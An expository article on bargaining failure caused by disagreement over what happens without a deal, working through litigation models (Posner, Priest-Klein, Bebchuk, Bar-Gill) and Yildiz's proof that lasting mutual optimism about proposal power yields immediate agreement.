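# Bargaining failure when the parties disagree about what happens without a deal

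## How two parties can find no deal that both accept

In bargaining theory, a negotiation fails when every party could gain from an agreement but the parties reach none (an impasse), or reach one only after destroying part of what they were bargaining over (a delay). Trials, strikes and wars are the standard cases. Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, cites Princeton University, which spent more than 40 million dollars on its legal defence against the Robertson family before the two sides settled in 2008. People who go to court know that lawyers are expensive, so ignorance of the cost can hardly explain why they don't settle sooner.

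One of the oldest explanations is that each party expects to do well if the talks fail. If both sides expect to win in court, both will want a settlement that reflects a win, and there may be no sum that both accept. Their expectations only have to differ by enough, and for a simple dispute one can calculate exactly how much. Talks can fail this way even when both expectations are reasonable and nobody is bluffing or hiding anything.

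### One lawsuit

A supplier sues a customer for 100,000 dollars. If the case goes to trial, the court will award all of it or none of it, and each side will pay 10,000 dollars in legal costs whatever the verdict. A party's fallback, which game theorists also call its disagreement payoff, is what it gets if the parties reach no deal. Here, each party's fallback is the outcome of the trial. Since nobody knows the verdict yet, each party can only value its fallback by what it expects. We assume for now that both are risk neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff.

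The supplier, as plaintiff, puts its chance of winning at 0.7. It therefore expects an average award of 70,000, and after 10,000 in costs the trial is worth 60,000 to it. This is its reservation value, the worst deal a party would still prefer to its expected fallback. The customer, as defendant, puts the supplier's chance of winning at 0.4. It expects to pay 40,000 on average plus its own 10,000 in costs, so it will pay at most 50,000 to settle.

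The contract zone is the set of deals that both parties prefer to what they expect to happen without one. Here it is empty, because the plaintiff rejects anything under 60,000 and the defendant rejects anything over 50,000. If the plaintiff's estimate were 0.55 and nothing else changed, the plaintiff's minimum would fall to 45,000, and both parties would accept any sum from 45,000 to 50,000.

The model does not predict which of those sums they would settle on. Posner (1973) pointed out in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* that an overlap is necessary but not sufficient for a settlement, since the parties can still fail to agree on a price. He assumed that this seldom happens between two parties, and thought the problem acute only where many must sign and each has a reason to hold out for more. The conclusion that parties with no overlap cannot settle does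 not depend on this assumption, because if neither side will sign a deal it thinks worse than trial, no procedure for making offers can produce a settlement.

### How large a disagreement it takes

Write J for the stake, p for the plaintiff's probability that the plaintiff wins, q for the defendant's probability of the same event, and c₁ and c₂ for the trial costs of plaintiff and defendant. The plaintiff accepts no less than pJ − c₁. The defendant pays no more than qJ + c₂. The zone is empty exactly when the plaintiff's minimum exceeds the defendant's maximum:

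pJ − c₁ > qJ + c₂

Collect the beliefs on the left and the costs on the right, then divide by J:

p − q > (c₁ + c₂) / J

The left side is the belief gap, the plaintiff's probability that the plaintiff wins minus the defendant's probability of the same event. The right side is the total cost of a trial as a fraction of the stake, which in the example is 20,000 over 100,000, or 0.2. A gap of 0.3 exceeds it and a gap of 0.15 does not. (At exactly 0.2 one sum survives, and it leaves both sides indifferent between settling and going to trial.)

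The width of the zone is the total costs minus the product of the gap and the stake. With no gap, the zone is 20,000 wide, the full amount a settlement saves. A gap of 0.15 narrows it by 15,000, to 5,000. A gap of 0.3 would narrow it by 30,000, which is 10,000 more than a settlement saves, so no deal is acceptable to both parties.

Only the difference between the two probabilities matters. If the plaintiff puts its chance of winning at 0.3 and the defendant puts it at 0.05, both think the plaintiff will probably lose, but they cannot settle because the plaintiff wants at least 20,000 and the defendant will pay at most 15,000. It also doesn't matter whose estimate is more accurate. In *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, Yildiz defines optimism only relative to the other party's beliefs and notes that the strategic analysis would not use an "objective" probability even if one were given.

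Posner's version differs in subtracting the costs of settling from the costs of trial, because a settlement saves only the difference. If drafting and negotiating a settlement cost each side 2,000, the saving in the example is 16,000 and a gap above 0.16 is enough for impasse. Posner also argued that bigger cases should go to trial more often, because once the gap is positive, a larger J raises the plaintiff's minimum faster than the defendant's maximum. With a gap of 0.15 and costs fixed at 20,000, the zone closes when the claim passes about 133,000. But costs are not fixed, as Posner admitted. People spend more on bigger cases, the spending changes their chances, and each side spends more in response to the other. He thought this made the conditions for settlement indeterminate, and he kept the simple model for want of a better one.

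Attitudes to risk also move the threshold. Suppose each side in the original dispute would give up 6,000 to avoid the gamble of a trial. The plaintiff's minimum falls from 60,000 to 54,000 and the defendant's maximum rises from 50,000 to 56,000. Both would now accept any settlement between 54,000 and 56,000, although neither expects a different verdict than before. Farber and Katz worked out this effect of risk aversion in 1979, for uncertainty about how a judge or arbitrator will rule.

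### Why knowing that a trial is wasteful does not help

If the plaintiff wins, it ends up with 90,000 and the defendant is out 110,000, so a settlement at 100,000 would have left each of them 10,000 better off. If the plaintiff loses, each is out 10,000, which both would have saved had the plaintiff dropped the case for no payment. Whatever the court decides, some settlement would be better for both sides than a trial, and both know this before they start negotiating.

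Both parties would do better to settle than go to trial at any sum between 90,000 and 110,000 if the plaintiff would win, but only at a sum between zero and 10,000 if it would lose. They have to agree on one sum before they know the outcome, and the sums each will accept depend on how much weight it gives each outcome.

Whether the trial is a mistake depends on whose beliefs are used to judge it. The plaintiff values the trial at 60,000 and the defendant values it at minus 50,000, so together they expect to gain 10,000, even though the trial is certain to cost them 20,000 between them. A settlement only moves money from one to the other, so its values add up to zero, and by the parties' own estimates any settlement leaves at least one of them worse off than going to court. Yildiz therefore calls disagreement in this static model Pareto-efficient, meaning that no available alternative would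 make one party better off by its own estimate without making the other worse off. In effect, the parties are betting on the verdict and paying the legal bills to place the bet. An outsider who shares neither belief sees two firms wasting 20,000. Yildiz warns against generalising this result, because when the parties bargain over many rounds, optimism can produce delay that is very wasteful even by their own estimates.

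### Where the beliefs come from

Two parties who have read the same file can put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 0.7 and 0.4 without either reasoning incorrectly, if they started from different priors. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before it receives any information particular to it. Suppose both sides read a document of a kind that is twice as common in cases the plaintiff wins as in cases it loses. A plaintiff that started at 0.54 should now believe 0.7, and a defendant that started at 0.25 should now believe 0.4. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them is about as wide as before.

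Much of economic theory rules this situation out by assuming a common prior, meaning that all agents start from the same probabilities and their beliefs differ only because of what each has learned. Two firms with a common prior and identical files would give the same number, so the belief gap would be zero. Yildiz's *Bargaining without a Common Prior* keeps the standard bargaining framework and drops only this assumption.

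Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An announcement to a full room comes close to creating common knowledge, but identical letters that each person opens alone do not. Models of optimism usually assume that the parties' beliefs are common knowledge. The plaintiff knows that the defendant's sincere estimate is 0.4, the defendant knows that the plaintiff's is 0.7, and each knows that the other knows. Both can subtract one estimate from the other and see before the first offer that the talks will fail.

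One would expect the plaintiff to lower its estimate on learning that a well-informed opponent thinks so poorly of its case. If the parties shared a common prior, it would have to, and a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976 implies that their probabilities could not still differ once both were common knowledge. Without a common prior, the plaintiff can treat the defendant's 0.4 as evidence of the defendant's prior and learn nothing from it about the judge.

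Mutual optimism means that each party rates its own prospects higher than the other party rates them. In the lawsuit, this means the belief gap is positive. Posner, who considered mutual optimism a principal cause of litigation, used the phrase to mean that one or both sides mistakenly think their case is stronger than it is. Parties who merely have different priors also fit the definition, though there may be no way to identify which one is mistaken. Mutual optimism does not by itself prevent a deal. The parties at 0.55 and 0.4 are mutually optimistic but still have a range of 5,000 in which they can settle.

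### A different forecast and a different idea of what is fair

These probabilities are all forecasts of what a court will do, but parties also disagree about what they deserve, and that alone can prevent a deal. If both sides in the lawsuit put the plaintiff's chance at 0.5, the plaintiff's minimum is 40,000 and the defendant's maximum is 60,000, so the contract zone is 20,000 wide. But the plaintiff believes that an honest reckoning of the invoices comes to 70,000 and would rather go to court than accept less, while the defendant feels the same way about paying more than 30,000. They go to trial, each giving up money to avoid a deal it finds unjust. The inequality does not cover this case because it assumes that a party accepts any deal better than its fallback.

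A series of verdicts can show that a party forecasts badly, and looking at the judge's record might bring the forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 closer together. Neither does much to resolve a disagreement about what is fair, because the losing party can still conclude that the judge was wrong. The two kinds of disagreement probably reinforce each other, since someone who thinks a claim is just will tend to expect a judge to agree. For that reason, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues asked the participants in their experiments both what a judge would award and what would be fair.

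### From Hicks to Shavell

The idea began as an explanation of strikes. The economist John Hicks published *The Theory of Wages* in 1932, and Ashenfelter and Johnson (1969) quote his view that "the majority of actual strikes are doubtless the result of faulty negotiation". Yildiz puts Hicks first among the writers who attributed costly delay to excessive optimism, though "faulty negotiation" on its own could mean much besides misjudged prospects.

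The algebra came from the study of courts. *An Economic Analysis of the Courts* (Landes, 1971) asks why so few criminal cases reach trial. Of some 7,500 felony defendants in 132 state county courts in 1962, 70 per cent pleaded guilty and 19 per cent stood trial. In Landes's model, the prosecutor will offer a sentence somewhat below what a trial would yield on average, because a plea frees resources for other cases, and the defendant compares the offer with the gamble of a trial. If the two agree on the probability of conviction, a defendant who is risk neutral or risk averse takes the plea. A trial therefore happens only if the defendant likes risk or the prosecutor thinks conviction more likely than the defendant does. Landes called the second possibility "the more interesting case" and showed that heavier penalties then generally make a trial more likely, as Posner found for larger stakes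 in civil suits.

Posner's 1973 article applied the same reasoning to civil suits, with the inequality in a footnote. In the same year John Gould noticed a curious result when both sides expect to lose. Posner illustrated it with a dispute over 1,000 dollars in which each side gives itself one chance in ten of winning. They could settle at anything from 100 to 900 dollars. Yet each would do better still, by its own estimate, if they went to trial and each bet the other 10,000 dollars on its own defeat. (Posner valued the bet at 9,000 dollars to each side. It is worth 8,000 after allowing for the one chance in ten of losing the stake, but the conclusion is the same.) He thought this had little practical importance, since the law would not enforce such a bet and each party would have a reason to throw its own case. The example does show that two people can trade on a difference in beliefs in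 either direction.

Shavell (1982), in *Suit, Settlement, and Trial*, then used the framework to compare rules for who pays the legal costs. By the end of the century the idea had a fixed name, "The Optimism Model", which is a heading in Kobayashi and Parker's (1998) *Civil Procedure*, an entry in an encyclopedia of law and economics.

Disagreement about what happens without a deal is one explanation of why talks fail, and it has two main rivals. The first is private information, meaning facts that one party knows and the other does not. A costly dispute can be the only credible way to reveal those facts, as in Cramton and Tracy's (1992) model of union contract talks, where disputes signal how much the firm is willing to pay. The second is inability to commit. The parties can see a deal that both prefer today, but one of them cannot bind itself to honour it tomorrow, and the other would rather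 fight now than rely on the promise.

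## What the theory of lawsuits predicts

### Risk aversion and legal fees

Two parties go to trial when their belief gap exceeds the cost of a trial as a share of the stake. Risk aversion, which Farber and Katz studied, adds to that cost. In the 100,000-dollar lawsuit, each side would pay 6,000 dollars to avoid the gamble, which raises the belief gap needed for a trial from 0.2 to 0.32.

Risk aversion gives parties little reason to settle when they are nearly sure of winning, which is when settlement is hardest to reach. In the usual approximation, the sum a person would pay to avoid a gamble is proportional to its variance, and a bet that one feels nearly sure to win has little variance. A plaintiff who would pay 6,000 to avoid a trial when it puts its chance of winning at 0.7 would pay only about 1,400 at 0.95.

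The gap between the two sides also depends on who pays the legal costs. So far each side has paid its own costs whatever the verdict, which is called the American rule. Under the English rule, the loser pays both sides' costs. The plaintiff, who puts its chance of winning at 0.7, then expects 70,000 from the award and faces a 0.3 chance of a 20,000 bill, so its minimum rises from 60,000 to 64,000. The defendant, who puts the plaintiff's chance at 0.4, expects a 0.4 chance of paying 120,000 and otherwise pays nothing, so its maximum falls from 50,000 to 48,000. The gap between the plaintiff's minimum and the defendant's maximum grows from 10,000 to 16,000.

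Under the English rule, the verdict decides who bears 120,000 instead of 100,000, while a settlement still saves only 20,000. If C is the total costs and J is the stake, the threshold falls from C/J to C/(J + C), or from 0.2 to about 0.167. Parties whose estimates differ by an amount between these two thresholds can settle only under the American rule. With estimates of 0.58 and 0.4, for example, they could settle at 48,000 to 50,000 under the American rule, but under the English rule the plaintiff wants at least 49,600 and the defendant will pay at most 48,000. Shavell also considered one-way rules, which shift costs only when the plaintiff wins or only when the defendant does. In this lawsuit, the threshold is about 0.18 under both.

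Bar-Gill (2002) notes in *The Success and Survival of Cautious Optimism* that scholars such as Shavell have for this reason generally favoured the American rule as better at promoting settlement. Langlais (2008), in *Asymmetric information, self-serving bias and the pretrial negotiation impasse*, finds the same ranking in a model that adds private information. The French rule, which lets a judge shift part of the winner's costs to the loser, falls in between. But the ranking depends on what the parties disagree about. If they agree on who will probably win and disagree only about the size of the award, they also agree on who will probably pay the costs, so the fee rule does not affect whether they settle.

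### All-or-nothing verdicts

Suppose a judge will decide what share of a 100,000-dollar claim is justified. The plaintiff is sure the judge will find 60 per cent for it, and the defendant is sure the figure will be 40. A trial costs 25,000, divided equally. If the award is proportional to the finding, the plaintiff expects to receive 60,000 and the defendant expects to pay 40,000, a gap of 0.2 of the stake. After trial costs, the plaintiff will accept as little as 47,500 and the defendant will pay up to 52,500, so they can settle. If instead the side with the larger share takes everything, the plaintiff expects 100,000 and the defendant expects to pay nothing, so the same disagreement about the merits produces a gap of 1. The plaintiff will then accept no less than 87,500 and the defendant will offer at most 12,500, so they can't settle.

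Andreoni and Madoff (2007), in *The Role of Judicial Discretion in Dispute Settlement*, prove a general version for parties who are uncertain about the finding. Let s be the share that the judge finds for the plaintiff, and let f(s) and g(s) be the probability densities that the plaintiff and the defendant assign to it. Assume that the plaintiff gives at least as much weight as the defendant to every value above one half, and no more weight to any value below. Then:

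∫₀¹ s(f − g) ds ≤ ∫½¹ s(f − g) ds ≤ ∫½¹ (f − g) ds

The left end is the gap under proportional awards and the right end is the gap when the majority takes all. The first step drops the values of s below one half, where f − g is never positive. The second replaces s by 1 above one half, where f − g is never negative, so neither step can lower the total. In the paper's numerical example, each side gives itself a 60 per cent chance of a favourable finding. The gap is 0.2 if the winner takes all and 0.1 if the award is proportional.

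The result depends on the assumption about one half. If the plaintiff is sure of a finding of 95 per cent and the defendant is sure of 55, both expect the plaintiff to take everything under the majority rule, and they settle near the full claim. Under proportional awards, their expectations differ by 0.4 of the claim, and they go to trial. An all-or-nothing rule widens the gap between the parties' expected awards when they disagree about which side of one half the finding will fall on, and removes it when they disagree only about how far past one half it will be.

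Andreoni and Madoff wanted to explain why disputed wills need a court to resolve them more often than other civil suits do. Earlier studies had put the share at 40 per cent for disputed wills, based on the probate records of a single county, and at fewer than 8 per cent for other civil suits. American judges can only uphold or reject a will or gift, whereas judges in England, Australia and New Zealand can alter how an estate is divided. Risk aversion would predict that disputed wills settle more often than other suits, because an all-or-nothing verdict is a bigger gamble and both sides should want to avoid it. Wills also differ in other ways, since the disputes are often bitter and depend on what a dead person intended.

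To isolate the effect of the judge's rule, Andreoni and Madoff ran an experiment with 80 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin. Pairs of students played a brother and sister disputing 400,000 dollars that their mother had transferred to the sister before her death. Every pair read the same case, except that half were told the judge would give one sibling the whole sum and half that the judge would divide it fairly. They had 15 minutes to negotiate in an online chat, and a trial cost each side 10,000 dollars. Ten of the 20 pairs settled when the judge could divide the money, and five of 20 when the winner took all. Andreoni and Madoff call the difference significant beyond the 1 per cent level, but the effect in their regression on the same pairs is 25 percentage points with a standard error of 15, which is much weaker evidence. Controlling for how far each pair disagreed beforehand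 raises the estimate to between 28 and 47 points.

The two groups were about equally biased, so the difference probably comes from the rule. But the inequality alone would predict even fewer deals than there were. When the judge could divide the money, the brothers on average expected an award of 245,000 dollars and the sisters expected one of 104,000. The gap was 0.35 of the stake and a trial cost only 0.05 of it, yet half the pairs settled. Some people may have disliked the risk of a trial, and others may have changed their forecasts as they talked.

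Final-offer arbitration, a procedure that looks similar, tends to increase settlement. The arbitrator must pick one of two proposals, but the parties write the proposals themselves and have a reason to make them moderate.

### Close cases and large errors

So far the two probabilities have been taken as given. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, derived them from the facts of a case and so could predict which disputes reach trial and who wins there.

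Negligence disputes can be arranged on a line by how careless the defendant was. The legal standard is a point on that line, and the plaintiff wins every case beyond it. Both sides know where the standard is, but each estimates the position of its own case with some error. The errors are independent, normally distributed around zero, and equally large on average for both sides. Each party knows that its estimate is imprecise and uses it to work out the probability that the case lies beyond the standard. The inequality then determines whether they settle or go to trial.

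Klerman and Lee give an example in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. The plaintiff's reading falls on the standard and the defendant's falls one standard deviation short of it. The plaintiff puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent and the defendant puts it at 16, a gap of 0.34, which is more than enough for a trial in the 100,000-dollar lawsuit. If both readings move two standard deviations in the defendant's favour, they are as far apart as before, but the probabilities fall to 2.2 per cent and 0.1 per cent, and the parties settle. A trial therefore requires a case that looks close and errors that put the plaintiff's estimate well above the defendant's. If the plaintiff had arrived at 16 per cent and the defendant at 50, they would have settled easily.

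The parties in this model are unbiased, in that plaintiffs and defendants each overrate their cases no more often than they underrate them. The disputes that go to trial are those in which the two sides' errors happened to make them mutually optimistic. Litigants at trial would therefore tend to be optimistic, even if people with disputes were not optimistic on average.

The theory predicts that plaintiffs win about half of the cases that go to trial if the parties judge their cases accurately. Only disputes close to the legal standard are then tried, and a case slightly above the standard is as likely to be tried as one equally far below it. Disputes are spread almost evenly across a narrow enough range, so about half the tried cases fall on each side. The prediction holds wherever the law sets the standard and however many very weak or very strong claims settle.

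Priest and Klein supported the claim with simulations and graphs. Lee and Klerman (2016) proved it rigorously 32 years later in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, showing that the plaintiffs' share of victories converges to exactly half as the errors shrink towards zero, for any distribution of disputes that is continuous, bounded and everywhere positive. Another claim, that the win rate at trial will be closer to half than it would be if every dispute were tried, holds only for some distributions. Priest and Klein's conclusion that one can infer nothing about the legal standard from win rates is generally false.

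The prediction also requires both sides to have the same amount at stake. A doctor who would lose patients as well as having to pay the award has reason to settle cases that another defendant would fight, and goes to trial mainly when confident of winning. Plaintiffs then win fewer than half the trials.

A more serious difficulty is that the proof relies on a limit in which no cases go to trial. As the parties' errors shrink, fewer pairs disagree enough to go to court. The United States is far from this limit. Priest and Klein thought it was close because only about 1 per cent of cases reached trial, but courts dispose of many cases on motions, without a trial or a settlement, and Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two thirds. That far from the limit, the mix of disputes still matters, and if most claims in a field are weak, plaintiffs will probably lose most of the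 trials too.

Lee and Klerman point out that Priest and Klein's model can be read in two ways. In the first, the parties share a prior about the whole mix of disputes, and each receives a private signal about their own dispute. Such parties should learn from each other, and critics have asked why the model doesn't let them talk. Lee and Klerman answer that it is unclear whether any procedure would get both sides to reveal their estimates truthfully. In the second reading, each side starts from a different prior that the other side knows, so the objection doesn't apply because there is nothing left to reveal. The predictions are almost the same under both readings.

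### When one side knows more

Lucian Bebchuk published a rival account, also in 1984, in which the parties share a prior but one of them knows more about the case. In his model, they may go to trial even when a contract zone exists.

Suppose the customer in the 100,000-dollar lawsuit knows how good the supplier's paperwork is. The supplier's chance of winning is 0.7 in half of all such disputes and 0.4 in the other half. The customer knows which kind this is, but the supplier knows only the proportions, so it puts its chance at 0.55. The supplier can make one demand, and if the customer refuses, they go to trial. The customer will pay up to 50,000 dollars if the supplier's chance is 0.4, and up to 80,000 if it is 0.7. A demand for 50,000 always succeeds. A demand for 80,000 succeeds half the time and otherwise leads to a trial worth 30,000 to the supplier, for an average of 55,000. So the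 supplier demands 80,000, and every customer with the stronger defence goes to court.

In those cases the estimates are 0.55 and 0.4, so the parties could have settled at any sum from 45,000 to 50,000. They fail to settle because the supplier does better on average by demanding more. The supplier learns from the refusal that its case is the weak kind and would then lower its demand, but the model allows only one demand.

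Defendants who are likely to lose accept the demand, and those who are likely to win refuse it. Trials are therefore disproportionately cases the defendant is likely to win, rather than the close calls of Priest and Klein. In the example, plaintiffs would win 55 per cent of cases if all went to trial, but they win 40 per cent of those that do. If the plaintiff were the better-informed party and the defendant made the offer, the selection would favour plaintiffs. Shavell showed in 1996 that any rate of plaintiff victory is possible in a model of this kind, depending on how the cases are distributed.

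Win rates alone are therefore poor evidence for either account. Plaintiffs lose most malpractice trials, which is what we would expect if doctors know more about their own conduct, but also what Priest and Klein's model predicts if doctors have more at stake. Gelbach (2016) shows that a generalised version of Priest and Klein's model can reproduce the pattern of trials and verdicts from any other model, so outcome data can reject the inequality only under limited conditions.

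Comparing tried cases with settled ones would be more informative. If trials result from errors on both sides, strong and weak claims should both settle and doubtful ones should go to court. If trials happen because defendants know more than plaintiffs, strong claims should settle and weak ones should go to court. This comparison requires someone to judge the merits of cases that no court decided, as expert reviewers have done with malpractice files. Another test is whether the win rate approaches one half as trials become rarer, which only Priest and Klein's model predicts.

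The parties' forecasts would also help tell the two explanations apart. In Bebchuk's model the supplier learns from the refusal, so by the morning of the trial both sides should put its chance of winning at 0.4, while parties with different priors would still disagree. For the same reason, forcing the customer to hand over its documents should prevent the trial if private information was the cause, but may do little if both sides have already read everything and drawn different conclusions.

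### Why optimism might persist

A little overconfidence can benefit people in a lawsuit by making them harder to bargain with. Experience and the market for lawyers may therefore not eliminate it, even though people who regularly go to trial out of overconfidence lose money.

Suppose the plaintiff's true chance is 0.5 and the parties always settle at the middle of the contract zone. If both parties estimate the chance correctly, the zone runs from 40,000 to 60,000 and they settle at 50,000. A plaintiff who believes the chance is 0.6 won't accept less than 50,000, while the defendant will still pay up to 60,000, so they settle at 55,000. The plaintiff gains 5,000 by being overoptimistic. At 0.7 the gain is 10,000. Above 0.7 the zone is empty, and the plaintiff goes to a trial that is worth only 40,000 on average.

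Bar-Gill turns this into an evolutionary model. Litigants with different degrees of bias meet at random, each as likely to be the plaintiff as the defendant, and the most profitable biases spread because successful lawyers attract clients and train juniors. Pessimists disappear, and so does anyone who overrates their own side by more than C/J, which is 0.2 in this lawsuit. If everyone ends up with the same bias, the only stable level is half of that, 0.1. Plaintiffs then put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 0.6 and defendants put it at 0.4, which leaves 50,000 as the only acceptable settlement, the same sum two realists would have agreed on. The optimism no longer benefits anyone, but a litigant who changes it does worse. A realist loses 5,000 per case, and someone slightly more optimistic than the rest never settles and loses 10,000.

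This changes the comparison of fee rules. Under the English rule the stable bias is about 0.083, half of that rule's lower threshold. Litigants become less optimistic where optimism costs more, so every pair settles under both rules and the American rule loses its advantage. But each pair has only one acceptable sum left, so any random error in how defendants read their cases sends half the pairs to trial. Bar-Gill finds that the stable bias then falls if the errors are small and rises if they are large. The market for lawyers also probably doesn't select for bias this precisely, since a lawyer's income depends on many other things.

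Bias can also benefit the biased party in Bebchuk's setting. If every defendant in the example with the paperwork underrates the supplier's chance of winning by 0.1, a customer for whom the true chance is 0.7 refuses to pay more than 70,000. A supplier who knows this lowers its demand to 70,000, and the customer saves 10,000. The customer benefits from any bias up to 0.2. With a larger bias, the customer refuses to pay even the 60,000 that the supplier can expect from a trial, so they go to court, and the customer pays 80,000 on average.

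The customer's bias works as a commitment only if the supplier knows about it and gives way. If the supplier doesn't know, it keeps demanding 80,000, the customer refuses, and they go to trial. The customer's expected cost is then 80,000, the same as without the bias, and the supplier ends up 20,000 worse off. Bar-Gill mentions that a client might create such a commitment deliberately by choosing a lawyer who is obviously optimistic.

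In 2002 Farmer and Pecorino added self-serving bias, a tendency to judge things in favour of one's own side, to Bebchuk's model. According to Langlais's summary, more bias in the uninformed plaintiff leads to more trials, while more bias in the informed defendant can raise or lower both the number of trials and the plaintiff's demand. Landeo, Nikitin and Izmalkov (2012), in *Playing against an Apparent Opponent*, object that Farmer and Pecorino make the defendant biased about the one thing it knows for certain. Experiments suggest that self-serving bias depends on ambiguity.

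In the model of Landeo and colleagues, the plaintiff privately knows its economic losses and makes a single demand. Both sides are biased only about damages for things like pain and suffering, which are hard to predict. Neither side knows that it or the other is biased, so each assumes the other expects the same award. Bias still commits both sides to tough positions and makes trials more likely, but the plaintiff's own bias leaves it worse off by weakening the advantage of making the only demand.

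The defendant's bias has an effect before any dispute begins, because a firm that underestimates what a court would make it pay spends less on preventing accidents, and more people get hurt. Landeo and colleagues also consider legal caps on damages for pain and suffering, which 26 American states had enacted in some form by 2007. In their model, a cap can increase the number of trials, contrary to the common expectation that it would reduce them. This can happen if the defendant regards the cap as low and the plaintiff regards it as high, because the cap then pushes their expectations further apart.

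## Why lasting optimism about bargaining power need not delay a deal

A lawsuit that the parties don't settle ends in a verdict, which they don't bargain over. In most other negotiations, a party that rejects an offer goes on negotiating. A firm and a union that fail to agree this week meet again next week, having lost a week's production. The least the union will accept today depends on the deal it expects later, and so on how strong it expects its position to be by then. Many writers applied the reasoning about verdicts to this case and concluded that if both sides expect to have the upper hand soon, both should hold out and the talks should drag on.

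Yildiz showed in *Bargaining without a Common Prior* that if two players will both stay optimistic about their bargaining power for long enough, and both know it, they agree at once, however optimistic they are.

### The model

Economists usually study such talks with a model that Ingolf Ståhl (1972) and Ariel Rubinstein (1982) developed. Two players divide a dollar by making offers according to a fixed schedule, and the dollar shrinks each time one of them rejects an offer. Because both players know the schedule, they can work out what each would get by waiting, and they agree on the first offer.

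Yildiz replaced the schedule with chance. Call the players Ann and Bob. At each date, chance picks one of them to propose a division. If the other accepts, the talks are over. If not, they move to the next date and the dollar keeps only a share δ of its value, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If nobody has accepted an offer by the last date, both get nothing. Ann believes that she will be the proposer at date t with probability p₁(t), and Bob believes that he will be with probability p₂(t). Optimism about date t is

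y(t) = p₁(t) + p₂(t) − 1

Only one of them can propose at a time, so if they agreed about the odds, the two probabilities would add up to 1 and y would be zero. If each puts their own chance at 0.7, y is 0.4. Bob gives himself 0.7 and Ann gives him 0.3, so y is also the amount by which Bob overestimates his chance, according to Ann, and vice versa. It corresponds to the belief gap in a lawsuit, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when each is certain of making the offer.

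The right to propose matters because refusing an offer shrinks the dollar, so the proposer can keep whatever a refusal would destroy. In this model, bargaining power comes only from that right. Few real negotiations have a rule for who proposes, though some legislatures come close, and Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, suggests that mediated talks do too. When the United States put its own proposal to the Israelis and Palestinians in December 2000, the terms could have been close to what one side would have offered, which would in effect have made that side the proposer. In other negotiations, the chance of proposing stands for whatever gives a party an advantage at a given moment.

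### Two dates and four dates

Let δ be 0.6. Suppose that Ann and Bob are each certain of making every future offer, and that each knows the other is certain too.

If there are only two dates, 0 and 1, the proposer at date 1 takes the whole dollar, because the other player has nothing to gain by refusing. Ann and Bob each expect to be that proposer. A dollar at date 1 is worth 0.60 at date 0, so each refuses anything less than 0.60 at date 0. Their demands total 1.20, more than the dollar available, so they wait until date 1, when one of them gets everything. The game has the same structure as the lawsuit, with the last offer in place of the verdict. With less extreme beliefs, the demands add up to δ(1 + y), and the players wait if y exceeds (1 − δ)/δ, which is 0.67 when δ is 0.6, as here, and only 0.11 when δ is 0.9.

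Now give them four dates and work backwards from the end.

At date 3, the proposer takes the whole dollar. At date 2, each demands 0.60, as in the shorter game, so there is no deal. At date 1, both know they won't agree at date 2, and each expects to get the whole dollar at date 3, which is worth 0.36 now. Their demands total 0.72, so a deal is possible, and the proposer offers 0.36 and keeps 0.64. At date 0, Ann and Bob are each sure of proposing at date 1 and keeping 0.64, which is worth 0.384 now. Their demands total 0.768, so they agree immediately. If Ann is the proposer at date 0, she gives Bob 0.384 and keeps 0.616.

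In both games Ann is equally sure that she will make the offer at date 1, but making it is worth less to her in the long game. In the short game she could take the whole dollar. In the long game Bob would refuse anything below 0.36, because he is sure that he will get everything at date 3. She thinks he is wrong, but she would still have to give him 0.36 to get him to agree.

### The sum of what both players expect

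Let V₁(t) and V₂(t) be what Ann and Bob expect to get at date t, before chance picks the proposer. The general argument tracks their sum, S(t), over time. The players have one dollar to divide, so S(t) would be 1 if they agreed about the future. Optimism can raise it to as much as 2, when each expects to get the whole dollar.

At date t, Ann refuses anything below δV₁(t+1) and Bob refuses anything below δV₂(t+1), so a deal has to provide δS(t+1). If that is more than 1, they can't agree, and each simply waits:

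S(t) = δS(t+1)

If it is 1 or less, the proposer offers the other player just enough to accept. That leaves the proposer with 1 − δS(t+1) more than waiting would bring. Yildiz calls this extra amount the proposer's rent. Ann therefore expects her waiting value, plus the rent with probability p₁(t):

V₁(t) = δV₁(t+1) + p₁(t)(1 − δS(t+1))

Bob's equation has the same form. When we add the two, the probabilities sum to 1 + y(t), and the result simplifies to

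S(t) = 1 + y(t)(1 − δS(t+1))

So the players' expectations exceed the real dollar by their optimism multiplied by the rent. The rent is small when they expect a lot from the next date. Here are the numbers for the four-date game, from the last date back to the first.

| Date | Total demanded, δS(t+1) | Result | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | deal | 2 |
| 2 | 1.20 | no deal | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.72 | deal | 1.28 |
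| 0 | 0.768 | deal | 1.232 |

### The proof

Yildiz first proves a lemma that if the players are not pessimistic about date t (y(t) ≥ 0) and S(t+1) lies between 1 and 1/δ, then S(t) also lies in that range.

Since S(t+1) is at most 1/δ, the players' demands at date t total at most 1, so they agree at that date. Since S(t+1) is at least 1, the rent is at most 1 − δ. Optimism lies between 0 and 1, so S(t) lies between 1 and 1 + (1 − δ) = 2 − δ. This upper bound is at most 1/δ, because δ(2 − δ) = 1 − (1 − δ)² ≤ 1.

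The proof works backwards. Suppose that y is at least 0 at every date up to some date T. Whatever happens after T, S(T) is at least 1. If the players would agree at T, S(T) is 1 plus a nonnegative term. If they would not, S(T) equals δS(T+1), which must be more than 1 because otherwise they would have agreed.

If S(T) is also no more than 1/δ, the lemma applies at T − 1, T − 2, and so on back to the start, so the players agree at all of those dates. If S(T) is more than 1/δ, they disagree at T − 1, and S shrinks by the factor δ with each step back until it is 1/δ or less. At that point S is δ times a number greater than 1/δ, so it is still more than 1. By the lemma, S then stays between 1 and 1/δ at every earlier date.

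The proof also limits how long the players can disagree. S starts at 2 or less and is at most 2δᴸ after L steps back, so they can disagree for L rounds only if 2δᴸ is more than 1. At δ = 0.9, the longest run of disagreement is six rounds, because 2δᴸ is 1.063 for six rounds and 0.957 for seven. If the talks have seven dates and each player is certain of making every offer, they wait for the last date and lose 47 per cent of the dollar. With eight dates, they settle on the first, and the proposer keeps about 0.52. At δ = 0.99, the longest run is 68 rounds, but the loss is still just under half. If the talks have no last date and the players never become pessimistic, they agree immediately.

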